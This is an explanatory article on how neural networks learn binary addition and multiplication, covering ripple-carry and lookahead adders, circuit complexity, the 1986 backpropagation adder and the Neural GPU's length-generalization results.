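# Neural networks that learn binary arithmetic, and why their procedures are hard to read off

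## Binary arithmetic as a test of learning an algorithm

Binary arithmetic is the addition and multiplication of numbers in base two, the notation that digital computers use. Researchers use it to test whether a neural network can learn an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input, however long. They show the network many sums with their answers, without stating the rule for adding, and then check whether it can add numbers that were not in its training data. Experiments of this kind go back to 1986, and Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, still call arithmetic the canonical testbed for learning algorithms.

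The rule for addition is short and well known, so a network's answers are easy to check. Finding the procedure that the network uses to produce them is much harder. It requires some knowledge of the procedures a programmer might have written, since there is more than one way to add.

### Adding in base two

In binary, each position is worth twice the position to its right, rather than ten times as in decimal, so the positions from the right stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The number 1011 is therefore 8 + 2 + 1, or 11, and 0110 is 4 + 2, or 6. Each binary digit is called a bit. Addition works as it does in decimal, going column by column from the right and carrying when a total does not fit in one digit. Two ones in a column leave 0 and carry 1, and three ones leave 1 and carry 1.

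| Column | First number | Second number | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading bit of the answer, 10001, which is 16 + 1 = 17. The carry that starts in the twos column passes through the fours and the eights. A run of neighbouring columns like this is called a carry chain, and long carry chains cause much of the trouble networks have with addition.

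Two formulas cover every column. Write a and b for the bits of the two operands (the numbers to add) and c for the incoming carry:

sum bit = a XOR b XOR c

next carry = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the sum bit is 1 when the number of ones among the three bits is odd. The next carry is 1 when at least two of the three are 1. A ripple-carry adder is a circuit that applies these formulas to each column in turn, starting from the lowest, and passes one carry bit to the next column each time.

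Binary addition passes only one bit of information, the carry, from each column to the next. Iowa State University's *Serial Adder and Arbiter Circuit*, a set of lecture slides, draws the adder as a machine with two states, "no carry" and "carry". The machine reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest. In the no-carry state, 00 gives 0, 01 and 10 give 1, and 11 gives 0 and switches the machine to the carry state. In the carry state, 11 gives 1, 01 and 10 give 0, and 00 gives 1 and switches the machine back. These eight transitions are enough to add numbers of any length. The machine is a finite-state transducer, a device with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one by one and emits outputs.

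A task is called regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can do it. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) point out in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* that addition is regular only if the operands arrive aligned, with the two lowest bits together, then the next two, and so on. In that layout, an older, non-neural method for learning automata can find the rule. If the whole first number arrives before the second, a machine that reads the input once from left to right must store the entire first number. An n-bit number has 2ⁿ possible values, so the number of states needed grows without limit as n increases. Kaiser and Sutskever chose this layout, which is harder to learn, for their network.

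### A faster adder with the same answers

The ripple-carry adder is slow because the top column can't be finished until the carry has passed through all the columns below it. Hardware designers avoid this delay with carry lookahead, which *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders* (Brent and Kung, 1982) sets out clearly. Each column first computes two signals using only its own bits. It *generates* a carry if both bits are 1 (g = a AND b), and it *propagates* a carry if exactly one of them is 1 (p = a XOR b). A carry leaves the column if the column generates one or propagates an incoming one.

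The same two signals also describe a whole block of columns. If the higher block has signals (g, p) and its lower neighbour has (g′, p′), the two together have

(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′)

Brent and Kung prove that this operation is associative, meaning that the grouping does not affect the result. The adder can therefore combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, with all the combinations in each round done at the same time. In the example 1011 + 0110, the columns from the right propagate, generate, propagate and propagate. The upper two columns form a block that propagates, and the lower two form a block that generates. Combined, the two blocks generate, so a carry comes out at the top. This takes two rounds, whereas the ripple-carry adder needs four steps in sequence. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the numbers' length. By Brent and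 Kung's count of elementary operations, adding two 8-bit numbers takes 12 time units in parallel against 15 in series, a small saving, but adding two 64-bit numbers takes 24 against 127.

Another variant, the Kogge–Stone adder, combines each column with a column 1 place away, then 2, then 4, and so on. *BROAD* (2026), a paper on arithmetic inside memory chips, uses it as its parallel method.

All these adders give the same answer on every input, so testing only a network's answers cannot reveal which adder it resembles, but measuring its timing sometimes can. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained grids of cells in which every cell follows the same learned rule and is influenced only by nearby cells. Their adders took about 3.5 extra update steps for each additional bit in the carry chain. A ripple-carry adder's delay would also grow in proportion to the length of the chain, while a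 lookahead adder's would grow much more slowly.

### Why multiplication is harder

Binary multiplication means adding shifted copies of a number. To multiply 111 by 111 (7 × 7), we copy the first number once for each 1 in the second, shifted left by that 1's position, which gives 111, 1110 and 11100. From right to left, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 ones. The ones column leaves 1. The twos column leaves 0 and carries 1. The fours column has three ones plus that carry, which makes 4, so it leaves 0 and carries 2. The eights column also comes to 4, so it leaves 0 and carries 2. The sixteens column comes to 3, so it leaves 1 and carries 1 into the thirty-twos column. The answer is 110001, or 32 + 16 + 1 = 49.

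In multiplication, the carry can need more than one bit. When two n-bit numbers are all ones, the middle column contains n ones, so the carries grow with n and a machine with a fixed number of states eventually cannot represent them. The machine must also keep the early bits available until the end, because every bit of one operand is multiplied by every bit of the other, whereas in addition an input bit affects later columns only through the carry. The product can be 2n bits long, as LaBRI's *Binary multiplication* notes in explaining a version of the method that keeps one running total instead of a stack of partial products.

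The difficulty disappears if one of the factors is fixed. Muller (1994) lists multiplication by a constant, along with addition, among the operations that need only a device of bounded size, however long the operands are. *Complexity of Linear Subsequences of $k$-Automatic Sequences* (2025) shows that an automaton with n states can check multiplication by n. When the lowest digits come first, its states are the possible carries. Tripling takes three states, for carries of 0, 1 and 2, and multiplying by 1,000 this way takes a thousand. When the multiplier is part of the input, no finite number of states is enough, so general multiplication is not a regular task even with aligned operands.

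Circuit theory instead separates addition from multiplication by depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Addition can be done at constant depth as the numbers get longer, with only polynomial growth in the number of gates, if a gate may have any number of inputs. This is possible because a column receives a carry exactly when some lower column generates one and all the columns in between propagate it, which can be checked with one large OR over many ANDs. The class of problems solvable by such circuits, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, is called AC⁰. Multiplication is outside AC⁰ but belongs to the larger class TC⁰, which also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Jeřábek (2020), in *Iterated multiplication in $VTC^0$*, states that addition is in AC⁰, that AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, and that multiplication is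 complete for TC⁰, so constant-depth circuits with access to multiplication can solve every other problem in the class. The worked example suggests that multiplication needs majority gates because it requires counting the ones in a column, which these gates make possible at constant depth.

Multiplication is still TC⁰-complete when the intermediate steps must be written out. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves this for decimal long multiplication, where the output includes every partial product, running sum and carry.

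These results are relevant to neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC$^0$*, proved that under certain assumptions about numerical precision, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so this bound would not explain a transformer's failure to learn it.

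### Inferring a rule from examples

Algorithm induction, also called program induction, is the task of inferring a general step-by-step rule from examples of its behaviour. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trace the field back to work that includes a 1964 paper by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so choosing among them requires some criterion beyond the examples themselves. Solomonoff proposed giving the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data, though no computer can carry out his scheme in full.

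Arithmetic suits the study of this problem because a computer can generate millions of sums with known answers, and because the rule is tiny compared with the table of its results. There are 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers and about 1.1 trillion pairs of 20-bit numbers, and each extra bit of length multiplies the table by four. The two-state adder has eight transitions at any length.

That gap gives a clear meaning to the difference between memorizing and generalizing. A network that has only memorized its training examples will fail on pairs it was not trained on, so experimenters hold some pairs back for testing. In a decimal example, *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) trains a network on between 500 and 500,000 of the million possible pairs in three-digit multiplication and tests it on others, counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right. A stricter test is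 length generalization, which requires correct answers on numbers longer than any in the training data, so a network cannot pass by memorizing short sums.

Papazov and colleagues showed that even complete data on short numbers can fit a wrong rule. Their learners are small controllers that move over a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time. The training examples are traces, which record each visible step in a correct calculation. The team built a controller for binary addition that matches the correct trace on every input of up to three digits but stops too early on longer inputs. They built another for multiplication that works correctly up to five digits. Training on all inputs of those lengths could not distinguish these incorrect controllers from correct ones. A 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold sets a more general limit on what input–output examples can identify. The incorrect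 adder needs 14 states and the correct one 11; for multiplication the figures are 38 and 32. A preference for smaller controllers would therefore select the correct rule in both cases, though the size differences are modest. The usual training methods for neural networks contain no explicit preference of this kind, so it takes experiments to find out which rule a network learns.

### Neural networks, weights and training

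A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic element, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Units usually come in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, often called "the weights" for short.

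A very small network can add one column of binary digits, a and b, together with the incoming carry, c. Three threshold units each compute a + b + c, with all weights equal to 1. Their biases are set so that the first unit switches on when the total is at least 1, the second when it is at least 2, and the third when it is 3. The second unit's output is the next carry. The sum bit is the first unit's output minus the second's plus the third's, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Copies of this network, chained together, form a ripple-carry adder. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that, for any fixed number of bits, there is a network that adds signed integers exactly, with width and depth that grow in proportion to the number of bits. Suitable weights therefore exist, but this does not guarantee that training will find them.

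Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples and measures the error with a single number, the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. This is gradient descent, and a training run may repeat it thousands or millions of times. Gradient descent needs slopes to follow, and a threshold function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so networks use smoother activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. As a result, units can settle at values in between. Training is driven only by the error of the output, so unless the experimenter adds a term to the loss for this purpose, nothing pushes the weights towards a tidy arrangement or a circuit an engineer would recognise.

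A network of plain layers has a fixed number of inputs, which is awkward for a rule that should work at every length. A recurrent network gets round this by applying the same weights again and again. At each step it combines the next input with its hidden state, the internal numbers left over from the step before:

new hidden state = f(W × input + U × old hidden state + bias)

Here W and U are tables of weights and f is the activation function. For aligned addition, the hidden state has to record one bit, whether there is a carry. Because it consists of continuous numbers, it may record that bit only approximately, and a small error that is harmless after twenty steps can grow large enough to matter after two thousand. The two-state machine cannot accumulate such errors, because it is always in exactly one of its two states.

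The outcome of training also depends partly on chance. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data, can produce quite different networks. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 versions of their network for each result, varying the settings as well as the seed, and usually only a few worked on 2,000-bit numbers. A report that "the network learned to add" may therefore describe the best of several hundred attempts.

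### From random tests to proof

Some papers report the share of correct bits, and others report the share of answers with every bit correct. This difference matters when comparing their claims of success, because the two figures can differ widely. If each bit of a 100-bit answer independently has a 99% chance of being correct, only about 37% of answers will have every bit correct.

The weakest common form of evidence is a test on operands with random bits. It measures how often a network succeeds on typical numbers, but reveals little about unusual ones, such as the very rare pairs that produce long carry chains.

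Structured tests use unusual inputs. The classic example is all ones plus one, where a carry from the lowest column has to travel the entire length. Price and colleagues found that networks which were nearly perfect on long random numbers failed on inputs of this type. However, a structured test can also miss a faulty procedure. Papazov and colleagues use "repdigits", numbers that repeat a single digit. In binary these make only four pairs, since each number is either all zeros or all ones. An adder that ignored propagation, and carried into a column only when the column just below had two ones, would get all four sums right, because every column in ones plus ones generates its own carry. It would fail almost at once on random numbers. Papazov and colleagues require perfect scores on both random pairs and repdigits before they count a network as able to add numbers of a given length, and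 they check every step of the calculation as well as the result.

Researchers can test an adder on every input if the operands are short. Zhechev and Walas trained 8-bit adders with ten different seeds, and all ten got every bit right on random tests. They then retrained two models with the same code and tested them on all 65,536 input pairs. One model failed on seven pairs and the other on six. A random test of 1,000 pairs would miss all seven about nine times in ten. The exhaustive test covered every input, but only at the running times used in training. When the researchers ran four of their models for longer, three had lost most of their correct answers by step 256, twice the longest training run. Exhaustive testing is also impractical for longer operands, since two 32-bit operands allow about 18 billion billion pairs.

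Only a proof can show that an adder is correct for inputs of every length, and for the two-state adder the proof is short. The machine starts in the correct state, since there is no carry before the first column. If its state equals the correct carry and its outputs are the correct sum bits after some number of columns, then checking the eight transitions against the two formulas shows that the same is true after one more column. By induction, the adder is correct for every length. A learner that acquires a rule that is correct on every possible input has achieved exact learning, which *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Papazov and colleagues, describes as the limit of length generalization.

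Testing all inputs up to a certain length can show that a plain finite-state transducer is correct at every length, if the number of states is known. By a classical result of automata theory, two such machines with m and n states that agree on all inputs of length m + n − 1 agree on all inputs. For controllers that can also write on an unlimited grid, Papazov and colleagues prove that no general method can supply a length at which testing can safely stop, so one has to reason about the structure of the particular controller. The proof for the two-state adder was easy because its states and transitions could be inspected, but a trained network has only weights to inspect. Papazov and colleagues therefore first convert their networks into explicit machines, a step called extraction, and prove those machines correct. The guarantee extends to the network itself only under the further assumption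 that its hidden states stay close to the machine's on every input. Tests support this assumption, but it has not been proved.

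## The two-bit adder of 1986

In their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a neural network to add two 2-bit numbers. The task was one of several small problems on which they tested backpropagation, a way of calculating how each weight in a network affects the error.

Hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the outputs, were hard to train because training examples give the right values only for the output units. Backpropagation therefore starts at the outputs and works backwards. An output unit's error signal is its target minus its actual value, multiplied by the slope of its activation function at that point. To get a hidden unit's error signal, we multiply the error signal of each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, add up the results, and multiply the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own activation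 function. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to times the value of the unit it comes from. With small steps, this amounts to gradient descent on the squared error.

Addition needs hidden units because the lowest bit of the sum is the XOR of two input bits, which a single threshold unit can't compute. If either input alone is enough to switch the unit on, both together push it further past its threshold, but XOR requires the unit to be off when both inputs are on.

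The adder had four input units, one for each bit of the two numbers, and three output units for the answer. Each number runs from 0 to 3, so there are only 16 possible inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on all 16, which left none for testing whether it generalized. The experiment can still show whether training can find useful hidden units and what those units compute.

### The network drawn by hand

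The chapter gives a minimal solution with two hidden units, one for each carry. The inputs connect directly to the outputs as well as to the hidden units, and most of the weights are +1. The first hidden unit computes the carry out of the ones column and switches on when both ones bits are 1. The second computes the carry out of the twos column. It receives the two twos bits and the first carry, and switches on when at least two of the three are 1. The top bit of the answer is a copy of this second carry.

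The middle bit of the answer should be 1 when the twos column, including the carry from the ones column, contains an odd number of 1s. Its output unit receives +1 from each of the two twos bits, +1 from the first carry and −2 from the second carry.

| Ones in the twos column, with carry | Input from these | Input from second carry | Total | Middle bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
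| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The weight of −2 corresponds to the two ones that each carry takes out of the column. In the lowest bit, likewise, the first carry cancels the two ones that produced it. Because the first carry feeds the second, the network is a ripple-carry adder. To add two m-bit numbers, the same design needs 2m inputs, m hidden units and m + 1 outputs.

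### Training and the sum 3 + 3 = 4

Training started from small random weights. Any input could connect to any hidden or output unit, and either hidden unit to any output. One hidden unit could also feed the other, but there was no connection back, because the training method, as used here, did not allow loops.

Sometimes training produced essentially the hand-drawn network, except that the top bit came straight from the inputs. Often it got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the error. Gradient descent only makes changes that lower the error, so it can't get from there to a better setting further away. Rumelhart and colleagues found that addition was the one problem that reliably led to local minima.

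They traced the failure to the one-way connection between the hidden units. The network learns the lowest bit first, using one of the hidden units. It learns the middle bit later, because that bit depends on the carry, so the middle bit doesn't affect which unit is used for the lowest. The other unit can receive the carry only if the lowest bit uses the unit at the sending end of the connection. About half the time, it used the unit at the receiving end instead. The network then answered every sum correctly except 11 + 11, the only one of the 16 sums that puts three ones in the twos column. It gave 100 instead of 110 (3 + 3 = 4), so it still got 47 of the 48 output bits right.

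The chapter is not quite right that the remaining hidden unit cannot then solve the problem. The second carry is 1 exactly when the sum is at least 4, and a threshold unit can detect this from the inputs alone by giving the twos bits double the weight of the ones bits. The remaining unit could therefore compute the second carry without receiving the first, so correct weights existed even after the "wrong" choice, but training did not reach them.

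It is also uncertain whether the failed networks were in true local minima. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, studied a small XOR network of a kind on which Rumelhart and colleagues had reported two stuck runs among hundreds. Bland started training from 2,744 points, chosen to cover every combination of on/off functions that the network's three units could compute. About 85% of these runs failed to find a solution in a practical time. Yet a search program could get from every stopping point to a solution without the error ever rising. Bland concluded that the stuck networks were on plateaus, in nearly flat trenches or at saddle points, where the error falls in some directions but not in others. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes a similar trap, a very flat channel that looks like a flat local minimum when training stalls in it. The 1986 chapter reports no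 such search for the adder, so its failed networks, which gave 4 as the answer to 3 + 3, may also have stopped where a path to lower error existed.

### One more hidden unit

Rumelhart and colleagues addressed this by adding hidden units, so that a wrong choice would leave another unit free. They found that the 2-bit adder always learned the task with three hidden units instead of two, and thought that larger numbers might need two or three extra units. They don't say how many runs they based "always" or "about half the time" on.

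A recent attempt to repeat the experiment had far less success. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026) is a collection of re-implementations, written largely by AI agents, of learning problems from papers that Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the chapter, published between 1981 and 2022. Its *Binary addition (two 2-bit numbers)* reports success with 3 of 50 seeds when there were three hidden units, and with none of 50 when there were two. This version was harder because it had no direct connections from inputs to outputs and none between hidden units. Two hidden units that are either on or off can form only four patterns, too few for the seven possible sums from 0 to 6, so without direct connections a network with two hidden units would have to rely on intermediate values. The comparison does not refute the 1986 result, but it suggests that the direct connections mattered a good deal.

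Starting weights matter too. Kolen and Pollack (1990), in *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, trained many small XOR networks and found that failures were uncommon when the random starting weights were between −0.5 and 0.5. As the range widened from ±2 to ±4, the share of networks that had not learned XOR after 50,000 passes through the data rose from 5% to 50%. A failure rate like "about half" therefore depends on how the starting weights were chosen as well as on the task.

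*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short paper in *Nature*, offers a possible explanation for why a spare unit helps: extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and these dimensions provide paths around the barriers. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) later proved something close to this for a simpler kind of network, using a "student" network that learns to copy a fixed "teacher" network. If the student is stuck at a poor minimum, one of its units can be split into two that together do exactly what the original did. The student's answers stay the same, but under certain technical conditions the new weights have a downhill direction that the old ones lacked.

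Extra units do not always work, though. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher network with three hidden units for which a student network trained to match it has bad local minima however many units the student gets. They also proved that, for a class of teachers that includes this one, a direct linear connection from input to output removes the bad minima, provided the student's output weights are not negative. The 1986 adder had direct connections and still got stuck, but the theorem does not cover it because the proof assumes a different activation function and normally distributed inputs rather than bits.

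The evidence on whether adding hidden units speeds up learning is mixed. In the 1986 chapter, the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. Kolen and Pollack mention several researchers who found that adding hidden units slowed training.

### Reading the three hidden units

The chapter lists the states of the network's three hidden units for all 16 inputs in one successful run, after 3,020 presentations of each input. The table below groups the inputs that give the same result.

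| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0 | on | on | on | 000 |
| 0+1, 1+0 | on | on | off | 001 |
| 0+2, 2+0 | off | on | on | 010 |
| 1+1 | off | on | off | 010 |
| 0+3, 1+2, 2+1, 3+0 | off | on | off | 011 |
| 2+2 | off | off | on | 100 |
| 1+3, 3+1 | off | off | off | 100 |
| 2+3, 3+2 | off | off | off | 101 |
| 3+3 | off | off | off | 110 |

Unit C is on when both ones bits are 0, and the network uses it to compute their XOR, which is the lowest bit of the answer. When unit C is on, it switches the output unit off. When both ones bits are 1, their direct connections to the output unit switch it off. When exactly one is 1, the output unit's positive bias keeps it on. This is nearly a mirror image of the hand-drawn solution, which detects two ones instead of two zeros.

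Unit A is on when the sum is less than 2. Unit B is on exactly when the sum is less than 4, so it is the inverse of the second carry. Rumelhart and colleagues call the conditions for unit B "more complex", but their table shows this simple rule.

No unit corresponds to the first carry, although adding the two ones bits to unit C's value and subtracting 1 gives it exactly. Someone inspecting the network would have to know to look for it. Unit A is puzzling because a network could add correctly without it. The middle bit should be on when the sum is at least 2, after subtracting 4 from any sum of 4 or more. Direct connections can supply the sum, and unit B can supply the subtraction. The table shows when unit A is on, but not whether the trained network relied on it.

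Even together, the three hidden units do not determine the answer. All three are off for sums of 4, 5 and 6, so the direct connections from the inputs have to distinguish these sums. Rumelhart and colleagues admitted that it was somewhat difficult to see how the weights always led to the correct answer, although one could verify that they did.

The spare unit thus made the adder easier to train and harder to read. This is only one run, but according to the chapter, wider experience also shows that hidden units often have no ready interpretation, especially when there are more of them than the task requires. Training usually produces distributed representations, in which a pattern of values across several units carries the information and each unit takes part in many patterns. It seldom produces local representations, in which one unit stands for one thing, as each hidden unit in the hand-drawn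 adder stands for one carry. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the book that contains the adder, has a separate chapter on distributed representations.

### A solution its authors had not expected

Spare hidden units could obscure what a network was doing, but Rumelhart and colleagues write that they often discovered more elegant solutions by giving a network too many and noticing that it left some unused. One solution that surprised them came from a network that detects symmetry, switching on its output if a string of bits reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. An obvious method is to compare the first bit with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, which takes more comparisons as the string gets longer. The trained networks needed only two hidden units, whatever the length.

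The *Nature* paper gives the weights a network learned for six-bit strings after 1,425 passes through all 64 inputs. One hidden unit has weights of 14.2, −3.6 and 7.2 on the first three bits, and −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 on the last three. Bits in mirrored positions have equal and opposite weights, so a symmetric string gives a total of zero. The other hidden unit has almost the same weights with the signs reversed. Both units have a negative bias, so they stay off when the total is zero, which leaves the output on.

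The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number, so each of the eight possible patterns in half of the string gives a different total. The totals of the two halves can cancel only if the halves mirror each other. If they don't, the difference is positive for one hidden unit and negative for the other, so one unit comes on and switches the output off. In effect, the network turns each half into a number and subtracts one from the other. A much later 8-bit adder also has weights that double.

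This result has held up better than the adder's. In cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, training succeeded with 20 of 30 random seeds, and 17 of those 20 networks had weights in the 1:2:4 ratio, though the largest weights were not always in the same place. The other three had somewhat different ratios but still classified all 64 strings correctly. The re-run coded the bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which made training more reliable.

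## The Neural GPU: trained on 20 bits, tested on 2,000

The adder of 1986 could take only 2-bit numbers. A recurrent network accepts longer numbers, but its hidden state usually has a fixed size and cannot hold a long enough input. In 2015 Kaiser and Sutskever, then at Google Brain, designed a network whose memory and running time both grow with its input. They named it the Neural GPU because, like a graphics processor, it does many small calculations at once. They trained it on numbers of up to 20 bits, and their best networks then added and multiplied random 2,000-bit numbers without an error in testing. A year later, Price and colleagues showed that networks of the same design fail on sums that random testing almost never produces.

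### One rule for every cell

The network works on a grid of cells, four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. For example, 5 + 14 written with the lowest bit first is 1010+0111, which has nine symbols. Each kind of symbol has its own list of 24 numbers, which training adjusts along with the weights. The lists for the nine symbols go into the nine cells of the grid's first column. The other three columns start at zero and serve as working space.

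The network then recalculates every number in the grid at the same time:

new s = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)

r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)

Here s is the current grid, and ⊙ means multiplying two grids number by number. The sign ∗ means a convolution, which computes 24 new numbers for each cell, each a weighted sum of the numbers in that cell and its eight neighbours. The weights are the same at every cell, and cells beyond the edge count as zero. U, U′ and U″ are three sets of these weights, and B, B′ and B″ are biases. The function σ is the sigmoid, and tanh is a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

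The grids u and r are gates with values between 0 and 1. Where the update gate u is close to 1, a cell keeps its old value, and where u is close to 0, the cell takes the new value from the tanh term. The reset gate r controls how much of each old value is used to calculate the new one.

The network has two of these units, each with its own weights, and every step applies both units once. It takes as many steps as the input has symbols, so nine for 5 + 14. It then reads the answer from the first column. A final table of weights turns the 24 numbers in each cell of that column into a score for each possible symbol, and the network outputs the symbol with the highest score. For 5 + 14 the output should be 11001, which is 19 with the lowest bit first, followed by blanks.

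The weights do not depend on the length of the input. Each set of convolution weights has 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 numbers, so the six sets have 31,104, and the network uses the same 31,104 for 2-bit and 2,000-bit operands. The grid and the number of steps grow with the input. A 2,000-bit problem has 4,001 symbols, so it takes 4,001 steps on a grid 4,001 cells long. The total work therefore grows with the square of the length, whereas an ordinary recurrent network's work grows in proportion to the length. Price and colleagues point out that this additional work could let the Neural GPU multiply by the schoolbook method.

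Information has to travel through the grid from neighbour to neighbour. Each unit applies two successive convolutions, one for the reset gate and one for the new value, so a step of two units can spread a bit's influence at most four positions. In a sum of two d-bit numbers, the bits that belong to the same column start d + 1 positions apart, because the first number comes before the second. The network has 2d + 1 steps, which is enough to bring the bits together and then pass a carry along the whole number one position at a time. A network that loses a carry halfway has therefore not simply run out of steps.

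### The comparison with cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which sets each cell's next state based on its current state and its neighbours'. Kaiser and Sutskever acknowledge that the Neural GPU differs from a cellular automaton in two ways. Its cells hold continuous numbers instead of states from a fixed list, and it has gates, without which training a network this deep tends to stall.

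They drew the comparison because much more is known about what cellular automata can compute. An automaton can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, using Atrubin's algorithm. The schoolbook method needs about n² products of single bits, but roughly n cells working at every step make n² updates in n steps. A local rule can therefore multiply within the Neural GPU's running time.

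Training does not necessarily find Atrubin's algorithm or anything like it. Kaiser and Sutskever made a video of the grid's numbers changing as trained networks ran. For the simple task of writing a sequence out twice, they could see the network moving part of its data along the grid. They describe no comparable procedure for addition or multiplication.

Unlike an automaton's cells, continuous cells can also accumulate small errors, and a Neural GPU trained on at most 41 steps has to keep these errors from building up over 4,001. This danger is real, since most of Zhechev and Walas's grid adders lost their answers when they ran for longer than in training.

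### The results at 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with two recurrent networks. The first was an LSTM, a widely used type of network with gates, plus an attention mechanism that lets it look back at any part of the input as it produces each symbol of the answer. It had about 200,000 parameters, compared with about 30,000 for the Neural GPU, and they trained both with the same techniques. The second was a stack RNN, which has an extra memory where items are added and removed at the top. They trained it with its designers' code and reported the best of 729 runs. The table shows the share of test answers with every bit correct.

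| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack RNN | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100% | not run | 0% |
| Multiplication | 25 | 100% | not run | 0% |
| Multiplication | 200 | 100% | not run | 0% |
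| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100% | not run | 0% |

The LSTM learned to add 20-bit numbers perfectly but got a quarter of its answers wrong on 25-bit numbers. It never learned to multiply, even on its training data. The Neural GPU's results stop at 2,000 bits only because the software could not handle much longer numbers.

The Neural GPU learned from a fairly small training set of 10,000 random examples for each length, or about 200,000 in total. For addition, even 100 examples per length produced some networks that worked on 200-bit numbers, but no network learned multiplication from so few.

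### The cost of a perfect score

Each 100% figure comes from the best of 729 runs. Kaiser and Sutskever tried every combination of three values for each of six training settings, with a new seed each time. Many of the resulting networks worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but few worked at 2,000.

They also needed several techniques to get that far. Training started with short numbers and moved on to the next length once the network got, say, 90% of the problems at the current length entirely right. They added random noise to the weight changes and used dropout, randomly setting between 6% and 13.5% of the grid's numbers to zero during training, presumably so that the network would learn to store information redundantly. Without dropout, no multiplication network generalized to 2,000 bits.

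Another technique, called "parameter sharing relaxation", made it easier to train one rule that has to work at every step. The network started with six sets of weights, which it used in rotation, and a growing penalty on the differences between them merged them into one. Almost all the multiplication runs that used this technique learned their training data. Few of the runs without it did, and none of those generalized.

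Kaiser and Sutskever also changed the gates. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so a cell that should keep a value loses a little of it at every update. If the update gate is 0.99 and nothing is added to the value, 44% of it remains after the 82 updates of a 20-bit problem, and practically nothing after the 8,002 updates of a 2,000-bit problem. They replaced σ(x) with 1.2σ(x) − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. This reaches exactly 1 once x is above about 2.4, so the cell can keep its value indefinitely. They thought the change helped slightly.

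Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, found that replacing all the S-shaped functions with straight-line versions that reach their limits exactly could help a great deal. Units can get permanently stuck where such functions are flat, so they added a small penalty to the loss to keep units from going far into the flat parts. Without the straight-line functions, the networks still learned their training data easily but did poorly on 200-bit numbers. This fits the idea that values are gradually lost over long runs, though they did not test that explanation.

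Their other main change was to let a third of the numbers in each cell pass unaltered from the left-hand neighbour and another third from the right-hand one, so that data could move along the grid as easily as it could stay in place. Pictures of the grid during a multiplication show slanting patterns in these directions. These changes let them drop parameter sharing relaxation, the extra columns and one of the two units. The new network took about 800 training steps to get 99% of the bits right in products of 200-bit numbers, compared with 30,000 for the original, though each of the new network's steps took longer.

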